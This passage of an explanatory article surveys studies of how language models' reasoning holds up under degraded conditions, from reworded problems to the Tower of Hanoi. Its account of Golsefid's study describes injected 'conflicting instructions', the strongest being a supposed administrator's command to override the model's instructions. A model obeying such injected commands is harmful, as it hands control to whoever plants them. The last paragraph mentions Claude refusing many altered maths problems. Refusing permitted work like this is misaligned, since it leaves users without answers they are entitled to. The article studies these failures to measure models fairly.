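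Part of that evidence has since weakened. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models on the main set of generated problems and found that switching from the original problems had a statistically significant effect on the performance of only eight. The generated problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several cases. A solver that does worse on 347 + 586 than on 12 + 9 may simply be poor at adding large numbers. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

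Changing the numbers in a problem creates a new problem, so those results concern generalisation as much as robustness. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, each with up to five levels, to produce 4,473 test questions. Six of the changes kept the numbers and the correct answer the same, and the seventh made the question unanswerable. The study tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The table shows the percentage correct on the original problems and a score for each kind of change, which gives more weight to questions whose text changed more. On unanswerable questions, a model scores well by recognising that there is no answer.

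| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Changed layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
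| Unanswerable questions | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini resemble the invented solvers A and B, at least for some kinds of change. GPT-4o mini scored 17 points higher than Phi-4-mini on the original problems and 38 points higher on problems with misspellings, but 13 points lower when Golsefid added background. Neither model is more robust in general, so someone choosing between them would need to know whether users are more likely to add background or misspell words.

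The two stronger models lost little or nothing when irrelevant sentences were added, although the same kind of change had caused large losses in 2024. The added sentences differ from the clauses used in 2024, so we can't compare the sizes of the losses directly. But it would be wrong to cite the 2024 result as evidence of a fixed weakness in language models.

Golsefid counts a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. By that standard, all four models collapsed when given conflicting instructions. The mildest level of conflict added a sentence tentatively suggesting another approach, and the strongest added a supposed administrator's command to override the model's instructions. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the second level, Phi-4-mini at the fourth, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash only at the strongest.

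Whether this is a failure of reasoning depends on which instruction the model should follow. Golsefid counts the answer to the original problem as correct, which is reasonable if the added sentence is an attack. However, a model that gives a different answer because it treats that sentence as an administrator's instruction may still have done the arithmetic correctly.

Of the five kinds of unanswerable question, the models did worst on those with impossible premises, such as one about a baker who bakes 12 loaves and sells 15 of them. Phi-4-mini correctly pointed out the problem 47% of the time. The other three did so only 7% to 8% of the time and usually calculated a number instead. Golsefid had asked for a numerical answer, which might have discouraged the models from objecting. But when essential information was missing, they recognised the problem at least 92% of the time.

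An impossible premise changes the correct response from a number to an objection, so adding one is not an answer-preserving change. A solver that does the calculation regardless of what else the question contains will do well with irrelevant sentences and badly with impossible premises. This may be why the model with the lowest accuracy on the original problems was the best at spotting impossible ones. A test with only answer-preserving changes would give high scores to models that ignore added details, even if those models would also miss impossible premises.

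### Why the studies disagree

*AgentNoiseBench* found large losses in nearly every model, whereas Golsefid found that strong models handled most answer-preserving changes well. Differences in the evidence available to the models probably explain much of this gap. A reworded arithmetic problem still contains every fact the solver needs, while a faulty tool can hide a fact or replace it with a false one. *AgentNoiseBench* also used noise designed to do as much damage as possible.

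Conflicting instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise in *AgentNoiseBench* too. The two studies also don't really conflict over whether reasoning models are fragile, because Golsefid tested only one model that she describes as reasoning-oriented, and the paired results in *AgentNoiseBench* contradict that paper's own general conclusion at least as often as they support it.

Paraphrasing did much more harm to Rabanser and colleagues' agents than to Golsefid's models, a result that is harder to explain. One possible reason is that an agent has to choose a series of actions, so a small difference in how it interprets a request may change which actions it takes. A short arithmetic problem involves fewer choices. Researchers could test this explanation by paraphrasing both kinds of task for the same models.

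### Instructions spread over a conversation

People often don't state everything they want in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them a complete set of instructions one piece at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the numbers over the next few messages.

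The researchers used 600 sets of instructions covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. GPT-4o mini played the user. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and ran each set of instructions ten times in each format.

Every model did worse in conversation on every task, losing an average of 39% of its original score. Models that received all the pieces of the instructions in one message kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instructions didn't cause the loss by itself. Models did worse in conversation even though they could try an answer after each message and the conversation ended as soon as they gave a correct one.

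In conversation, GPT-4.1 kept 62% of its score, about the same share as Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and weakest models in the test. GPT-4.1 therefore lost more points but still scored much higher. Reasoning did not help either, since o3 kept 64% and DeepSeek-R1 61%. Laban and colleagues found that reasoning models gave longer replies, and that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted.

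The researchers compared the ten runs of each set of instructions to find out whether the models had lost ability or become less reliable. They measured best-case performance as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, best-case performance fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. They concluded that most of the loss came from unreliability.

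The models could still solve most of the problems some of the time, so that conclusion is right in one sense, but the split may understate their loss of ability. Four of the six kinds of task were pass-or-fail, and on these a model's best-case score (its 90th percentile) is 100 whether it succeeds two times in ten or eight. A model that went from eight successes to two would be far less likely to solve the problem, but its best-case score and its unreliability would stay the same.

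Models often guessed at missing details, offered a complete answer too early, and kept relying on that answer after the user supplied more information. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the original instructions at once and 59.1 when they were spread over the conversation. Restating everything in a final message raised the score only to 76.6. That message contained all the information the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation must still have been lowering its score.

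Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects each word a model chooses, didn't solve the problem either. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability with complete instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversation it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user was also set to the lowest temperature. A slightly different early reply can prompt a different next message, so small differences have more chances to grow in a conversation.

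Newer models have the same weakness, to varying degrees. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in conversations where users revised what they wanted. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% of its single-message level, with the largest drop for DeepSeek V3.2 on database questions. In programming tasks, GPT-5.1 often used all 100 of its allowed tool calls. Following revisions to a request is harder than following additions that complete it, so these losses are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

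*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) spread questions over several messages for systems that look up documents before answering. Most did worse than when they got the question in a single message, but at least one model did nearly as well. Some systems lost accuracy when the question was rewritten as a set of clues, even with all the clues in one message. Others found the right documents but failed to use them as the conversation went on.

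In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost about twice as many points but still scored higher. The patients' later questions may have been harder than their first ones, in which case the figures overstate the effect of conversation.

### Capped and interrupted reasoning

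Written reasoning takes time and costs money, so developers often limit it. A model that reaches the limit may fail because it hasn't finished rather than because it reasons badly. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked seven models whether all the logical conditions in a set could be true together. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, frequently exceeded the maximum length, and the researchers marked those answers wrong.

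Counting unfinished answers as wrong is fair if the limit is part of the task, as in a timed exam. But the resulting score would be a misleading estimate of what the model could work out with a higher limit. Reporting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones would let readers see how much of the loss came from the limit.

A model could also appear to cope by always answering that the conditions were compatible. The researchers therefore had it label each statement true or false, and used a program to check that the labels satisfied every condition.

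An experimenter can also stop a model partway through its reasoning and demand an answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models sometimes continued to reason inside the answer. If an experimenter stops a model after 1,000 tokens and it writes another 600 tokens of reasoning in its answer, plotting its accuracy at a budget of 1,000 would overstate its robustness to a short budget. The experimenter has to count all the text toward the budget, including the answer.

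Some models respond better to a gentler request, which tells them to hurry but lets them continue. Given this request, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS generally wrote less, whereas Magistral, from the French company Mistral, hardly changed. When the request came 90% of the way through a model's reasoning, the model sometimes wrote more than it would have without the request.

### Rounding inside the model

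A model's calculations can become less exact even when the question stays the same. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the result is 1,010.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but their agents still gave different results on repeated runs. They name rounding of this kind as one likely cause, along with changes in how many requests a server handles together. This is a failure of consistency, because nobody deliberately degraded the conditions.

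Coarsely rounding a model's stored numbers to save memory is a much larger change. To measure its effect, an experimenter has to give the original model and the rounded copy the same problems with the same reasoning budget. The problems should include long tasks, where small losses of accuracy build up. Rabanser and colleagues didn't make that comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy a rounded model would lose.

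### Errors that lead to more errors

If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate and never corrects them, we can work out how long a task it can complete. With a chance p of getting each step right, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that a small gain in accuracy on short tests can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

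Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of several common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Every turn uses the same procedure, and the instructions leave nothing to plan. They wanted to separate carrying out a plan from making one, because critics had treated failures on long puzzles as failures to reason.

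The experiment tested four sizes of Qwen3 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, at first without written reasoning. All but the smallest model of each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, though they had hardly any advantage on the first.

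Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the total should have been 50 but the model had 40, and the next word was worth 7, then 47 counted as correct. Later turns were therefore not marked wrong just because the model carried an early mistake forward.

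Accuracy might decline because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history of the same length in which they controlled the proportion of errors. With no errors in the history, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than on the first turn, so length did some harm. Adding errors lowered it further. Because the researchers chose the errors themselves, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause new ones, and not just that a struggling model makes mistakes throughout.

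Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not of errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the biggest Qwen3 model were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct, but got worse as it contained more errors. This may be because language models predict what comes next, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

Switching on the Qwen3 models' trained reasoning mode removed the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the models' written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the history also helped models without this mode, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

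By contrast, the reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested got lost in conversation as often as the other models. In the dictionary task, a model can recompute the total from the earlier words and their values, so it can safely ignore its earlier outputs. In a conversation about what the user wants, it has to separate the user's requirements from its own earlier assumptions, and it may not be able to.

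Written reasoning also allowed models to do many more steps in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add even a few numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. A short program could add the same numbers without error, so an agent with a calculator could exceed these figures.

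A running total is much simpler than real work, where an agent may have several good plans and can sometimes undo its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues report that agents' own errors also lead to further errors on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which tests the same range of Qwen3 models, adds that length alone can lower performance, citing work by Du and colleagues in which this happened even when the extra length was only blank space.

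Mistakes can also spread more directly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave out a filter or use the wrong identification number early on, and then treat the result as correct in every later step. They often patch the latest problem instead of rechecking the assumption that caused it. Each later step may be sound in itself, so an examiner assessing the agent's reasoning has to find the first mistake, not just count wrong results.

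The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was only about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps. Both declined less steeply when run through their makers' coding tools (Codex CLI for Astra and Claude Code for Fable), and Astra with Codex CLI declined least of all. The benchmark doesn't control the errors in each model's history, so it is unclear whether earlier mistakes caused the decline or longer scenes were simply harder to build.

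## What a failure under worse conditions shows about competence

A model that writes good code for short scenes and bad code for long ones may not understand how one event causes the next. Or it may understand this well enough and lose track of a long program. The falling score fits both explanations. People who treat such a score as proof that a model can't reason are relying on an argument that they rarely write out:

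1. The reasoner fails a harder version of a task.
2. The harder version requires only the competence in question.
3. Nothing else explains the failure.
4. So the reasoner lacks the competence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them can be false.

### Testing the premises

An examiner can misjudge whether a reasoner has failed. A grading program may mark "0.5" wrong because it accepts only "1/2", or a test may include a question with no right answer. A drop in score from 98% to 90% is also weak evidence that a reasoner can't do the task, since it still gets nine questions in ten right.

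The harder version of a task can also have other requirements that are easy to overlook. Earlier language models were notoriously bad at counting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* attributes this to the way models receive text. Software cuts the word into chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never gets the separate letters. A person who has heard a foreign word but never seen it written would have similar trouble counting its letters, and we wouldn't conclude from this that the person can't count.

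Sometimes a reasoner fails a test because it has no motive to do what the test requires. In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal and see whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal could recognise itself and still not bother to remove the mark.

Nobody can rule out every other explanation, so *Deflating Deflationism* gives a version of the argument with a weaker conclusion, that the failure should lower our confidence in the reasoner's competence. How far it should fall depends on how often a competent reasoner would fail the same test. Suppose we start at 50%, and a reasoner without the competence would fail 95% of the time. If a competent one would fail only 10% of the time, a single failure lowers our confidence to

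(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 9.5%

If the test takes place in a room so noisy that a competent reasoner would fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers our confidence that the person is competent only to 39%. Repeating the test in the same room may not help much, because someone who can't hear the questions will fail every time.

### Cohen's defence of human reasoning

Psychologists and philosophers argued over failures of this kind in people long before language models existed. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found that people make predictable mistakes in logic and probability, and some researchers drew pessimistic conclusions about human rationality. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2008) that no experiment could show people to be irrational. He begins by observing that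 the students who do badly in these experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation.

That observation is weaker than it looks. Institutions have written procedures, calculators and colleagues who check each other's work, so they could function well even if their members reasoned badly alone. Cohen's main argument, which Stein (1994) examines in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, does not depend on it:

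1. Our standards of good reasoning come from our intuitions about which arguments are good. We adjust general principles and particular judgements until they agree, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium.
2. A theory of people's competence at reasoning comes from the same intuitions by the same process, much as a grammar comes from speakers' judgements about sentences.
3. So the standards and the competence cannot differ.
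4. So people's mistakes in experiments must have some other cause.

The other cause might be a slip, a misleading question, or an experimenter who applied the wrong standard. If Cohen is right, people's failures are never due to missing competence, whatever the experiment finds.

Stein, in *Without Good Reason*, concludes that we have to study people to find out whether they are rational, because the answer doesn't follow from the concept of rationality. One reason to agree is that standards of reasoning don't come only from ordinary intuitions. Mathematicians have worked out that a fair coin is no more likely to land tails after five heads, and they don't revise probability theory when gamblers feel otherwise. But a theory of the gamblers' competence has to describe how the gamblers think. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that some people still believe tails is due after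 thinking it over. These people are reasoning well if judged by their own considered intuitions.

Even if we reject Cohen's general argument, he may be right about a particular mistake. Kahneman joked that defenders of human rationality have a lawyer's kit of excuses, including temporary insanity, entrapment and judicial error, one of which is sure to work. To test an excuse, we need to know what else we would see if it were true.

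### Slips and systematic errors

Keith Stanovich and Richard West reasoned that if people reason well apart from random slips, someone who makes a mistake on one kind of reasoning test should be no more likely than anyone else to make a mistake on another. As Hitchcock (2000) recounts, they gave the same people tests of syllogisms, statistical reasoning, evaluating arguments, and choosing which evidence would test a rule. Scores on every pair of tests were modestly correlated, except for statistical reasoning and evaluating arguments.

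Stanovich and West also compared people's reasoning with their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The correlation was 0.47 for syllogisms in which logic conflicts with belief, and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three tests. In a second experiment, it was about 0.2 for tasks such as judging whether two things tend to occur together. They concluded in 2000 that slips are only a minor reason why people's reasoning falls short of the standards. In later work, the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and many reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) also cites positive correlations between tests of rationality and fluid intelligence.

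These correlations rule out less than they seem to. Some people may be careless on every test. Someone who slips on 30% of all questions will tend to do worse on every test than someone who slips on 10%, even though each slip is random. We would also expect a correlation with ability if less able people know the rules but run out of working memory when applying them. Stanovich and West allow for this, and treat a lasting shortage of mental capacity as a separate explanation from both slips and irrationality.

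On some tasks, ability made almost no difference. For example, people tend to overestimate how likely their own answers are to be right, and those with more capacity were about as overconfident as those with less. A shortage of capacity is therefore a poor explanation for this overconfidence.

Carelessness does not easily explain the direction of people's errors. Random slips should make people reject valid arguments and accept invalid ones at the same rate whether or not they believe the conclusion. But in experiments on belief bias, people accepted far more invalid arguments when they believed the conclusion.

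### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone uses this case to argue that researchers should make similar allowances when they compare people with machines. He proposes three rules, each based on an experiment in which a difference between human and machine vision shrank or disappeared.

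One rule is to give machines the same limits as people. A change too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network mistake a cat for a dog, which seems to show that the network sees very differently from us. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks when the image first passed through a model of the human retina. The changes they found made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly.

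Researchers can also test people under the same limits as machines. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list that doesn't include "some grey bars". Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and had them choose from a few of the networks' labels. People picked the network's label more often than chance.

Firestone's remaining rule is to fit the task to the reasoner. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops suddenly. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually on the same patches, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human recognition works in a fundamentally different way. But they had found the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues found patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy dropped suddenly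 too.

A comparison that follows these rules can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Similarly, Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks learned other relations easily, such as whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance on this one. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. The networks had clear images and only two possible answers, so Firestone found no superficial explanation for the failure.

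That conclusion applied to networks of a particular design and training. In 2023 Tartaglini and colleagues found that some networks pretrained on large collections of images could learn to judge sameness, even for new kinds of shape. The earlier networks still lacked this competence, but their failure didn't show that neural networks in general can't acquire it.

### Auxiliary factors in language models

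An auxiliary factor is something outside the competence being tested that causes a failure. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily look for such factors when people fail but seldom when language models do. They identify three that can affect models.

The first is an extra demand made by the task. To test whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", a researcher can ask it which sentence is better or check which one it assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank (2024) compared these methods and found that models often did better when researchers read off the probabilities. Asking tests whether the model can comment on grammar as well as follow it. These are separate abilities, since many people speak grammatically but couldn't say what is wrong with a sentence.

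A model may also fail because the problem needs more sequential calculations than it can do when it has to answer at once. With a larger reasoning budget, it often succeeds, as in the problems about lines of people.

The remaining factor is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so nine plus five is two. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and then developed a general method. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers interfered with the general method on new sums. Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks can use several methods at once, which may interfere with each other.

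Like Kahneman's kit of excuses, these factors could be used to explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a factor should excuse a failure only if it lies in parts of the system that don't explain its successes. For a model that adds by carrying digits, a carrying error is a failure of competence, but printing the correct sum in a format that the examiner's program can't read is not.

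### Nested sentences

In "The lawyers that the judge near the windows admires are here", the verb "admires" has to match "judge", although "windows" is closer, and "are" has to match "lawyers". Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and language models on nested sentences like this one. People did better, which suggested that the models had not learned how nesting works.

Lampinen (2023) objected that the test gave people instructions, training and feedback, while the models had to complete the sentences without any indication of the task. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. He also re-examined the human results and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

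A few example sentences are far too little to teach English grammar from scratch, so the models must already have had most of the competence they needed. The examples may have shown them which part of it to use. The human participants probably benefited from their training in the same way, since they already knew English when it began.

The reply weakens the original conclusion more in this dispute than in the other two. But Lakretz and colleagues' results still show that the models did badly without guidance, which matters to anyone who plans to use them without it.

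### Shuffled alphabets

The dispute over letter puzzles is harder to settle. Language models did worse on these puzzles when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated the objection that the models might not understand the new alphabet, so they asked the models which letter came before or after a given one. The models mostly answered correctly.

Webb and colleagues attributed the failures to the need to count. They replied that naming the next letter doesn't test counting, because some puzzles require moving two places along. They also found that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs solved puzzles with a shuffled alphabet about as well as people did. Lewis and Mitchell could answer that the model needed no program for the ordinary alphabet, so it may have been relying on its familiarity with that sequence.

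Millière and Rathkopf add that people can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they count, so the same demand can be much harder for a model to meet than for a person.

A better test would number the letters in the puzzle. The model would still have to work out that the last letter moves forward two places, but it could then find the new letter by adding 2 to the old letter's number. The numbers would help only with counting, whereas a program could work out the whole answer, including the pattern. If the model still failed, Webb and colleagues' explanation would be hard to defend.

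### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves required, then

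M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

Since one disk takes one move, this gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although the method stays the same.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the method in the prompt hardly helped. Many readers concluded that these models don't really reason.

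Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had run into output limits. Some had written that they were stopping because the list would be too long. When he asked for a short program to print the moves, models produced one that worked for 15 disks. Lawsen later said he wrote the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but its main objections deserve an answer.

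The table gives the length of the list in tokens, assuming ten per move, and the probability of a perfect list for a model that has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake on each move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% |

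The limit was about 64,000 tokens, so on these assumptions a list for 12 disks would fit and a list for 13 would not. This explains failures on the tallest towers, but at eight or ten disks the limit could matter only if the model wrote the whole list many times while reasoning.

Small errors could explain more of the failures. A person who made one mistake in a thousand moves would seem to understand the puzzle very well, yet would almost never finish 12 disks without a mistake. Whether that person lacks the competence depends on whether the task is to know the method or to carry it out for thousands of moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the method hardly helped, which suggests that carrying it out was the main difficulty.

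The programs are weaker evidence than Lawsen supposed. Solving the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could produce the program from memory.

His objection to a companion puzzle was correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The boat held three people in the larger puzzles, which can't be solved that way with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had therefore marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. This doesn't explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

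In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The models still struggled at around eight disks, so the output limit does not fully explain their failures on this puzzle. On river-crossing puzzles that had solutions, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Their apparent collapse on large river crossings had occurred because the earlier test included puzzles that could not be solved.

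In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used the small model GPT-4.1-mini to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the method, asked for one move at a time, and used voting to remove mistakes. The whole system deserves the credit, since the researchers divided up the work, but the result shows that a model can carry out each step reliably enough if something else keeps track of the overall task.

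Models working on their own have also improved at long tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 kept a running total for more than twice as many steps as the number of moves a ten-disk puzzle requires. Adding numbers is a different task from moving disks, but after the progress of 2026 it would be a mistake to treat eight disks as a fixed limit on what language models can do.

### Success without the competence

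An examiner can make the opposite mistake by inferring competence from success under good conditions, as with Kevin and the vases he had memorised. *Deflating Deflationism* describes a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, perhaps because the tutor had been reusing questions. Here the failure is informative because it shows that the student lacks the competence that the tutor's tests suggested.

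Language models have made a similar mistake on a well-known riddle. A father and son are in a car crash that kills the father, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave that answer even when the riddle said the mother had died in the crash. They were apparently matching the familiar riddle to its usual answer.

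People make this kind of mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. *Deflating Deflationism* concludes that such mistakes don't prove that a reasoner can only match patterns. They do show that the right answer to the original riddle is poor evidence of reasoning, because a reasoner could get it by reasoning or by matching patterns.

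New questions can help rule out memorisation, but it isn't clear how new they have to be. If only the names in a riddle change, a memorised answer may still work. A completely different story rules out memory more convincingly, but it may add an auxiliary factor, such as the need for new knowledge or a longer chain of reasoning. Testing several versions, some closer to the original than others, is therefore more useful than testing one.

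### Tests that separate the explanations

The most direct test is to supply whatever the reasoner may have lacked. Suppose a model solves 95% of ordinary letter puzzles and 40% of shuffled ones. If numbering the letters raises its score on the shuffled puzzles to 90% and doesn't change its score on the ordinary ones, trouble with counting probably caused most of the loss. If the score on the shuffled puzzles rises only to 45%, most of the loss probably had another cause.

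Restoring a resource can also give away the answer. To check for this, the examiner should offer the same help to a reasoner known to lack the competence. A student who has never learned algebra gains little from extra paper but a great deal from a worked solution to the same problem, so only the paper is fair to restore.

Making conditions gradually worse can separate causes of failure that look alike at the extremes. On the Tower of Hanoi, an extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate should roughly square the chance of success. A model that solves 95% of towers at one height should solve about 90% at the next, then 81%, then 66%. If its success rate falls from 95% to almost nothing with one extra disk, occasional slips are not the cause. An output limit could produce such a drop, but doubling the limit should then move the drop by about one disk. If the drop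 doesn't move, the limit is not the cause either.

Wrong answers are often more informative than the score. In one puzzle, a shuffled alphabet begins K, D, S, A, M, F, R, T, and the reasoner has to say what AMF becomes if KDS becomes KDM. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is AMT. A reasoner that answers AMR has probably found the pattern and miscounted. AMH suggests that it found the pattern but used the ordinary alphabet, moving from F to H. AMM copies the last letter of the example, which suggests that it missed the pattern. All three answers score zero, but only AMM is good evidence that the reasoner failed to see the analogy.

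One such answer could be a guess, so the examiner needs enough puzzles to see whether the same kind of error recurs. The puzzles also need to be ones where each explanation leads to a different answer. If the letter two places along were the same in both alphabets, the examiner could not tell which alphabet the reasoner had used.

Researchers can also examine a machine's internal workings. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the network's calculation that belonged to the general method of addition, its performance on new sums began to improve before the complete network's did. This is strong evidence that the competence was already developing while the score was still poor. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that experiments that intervene on a model's internal workings can also help test theories of linguistic competence.

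Finding a general method inside a large language model is much harder than finding one in a small network that only adds. Researchers also have to avoid what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be real competence. Nanda and colleagues' network added using sines and cosines, as if turning the hand of a clock. Hardly anyone adds that way, but the method works for sums that weren't in the network's training data.

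## Measuring competence and robustness separately

Testing a reasoner in good and bad conditions produces at least two scores. The baseline score, from good conditions, estimates competence. Estimating robustness requires comparing the scores, and different ways of comparing them can rank the same reasoners in opposite orders.

### Drops and ratios

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy,

drop = p₀ − p₁

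where p₀ is accuracy at baseline and p₁ is accuracy in the degraded condition. Between the good and bad conditions, solver A in the invented example drops 48 points and solver B drops nine.

Reported drops in accuracy are easy to misread. If a model's accuracy starts at 80% and has "a 50% drop", it could now be 30% or 40%, depending on whether the drop is 50 percentage points or half the original accuracy. A drop can also combine different kinds of failure. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways and found that the leading models mostly withstood the changes, except that Claude refused to answer many of the altered problems. Refusals lower accuracy as much as wrong answers do, but they aren't evidence of poor mathematical reasoning.

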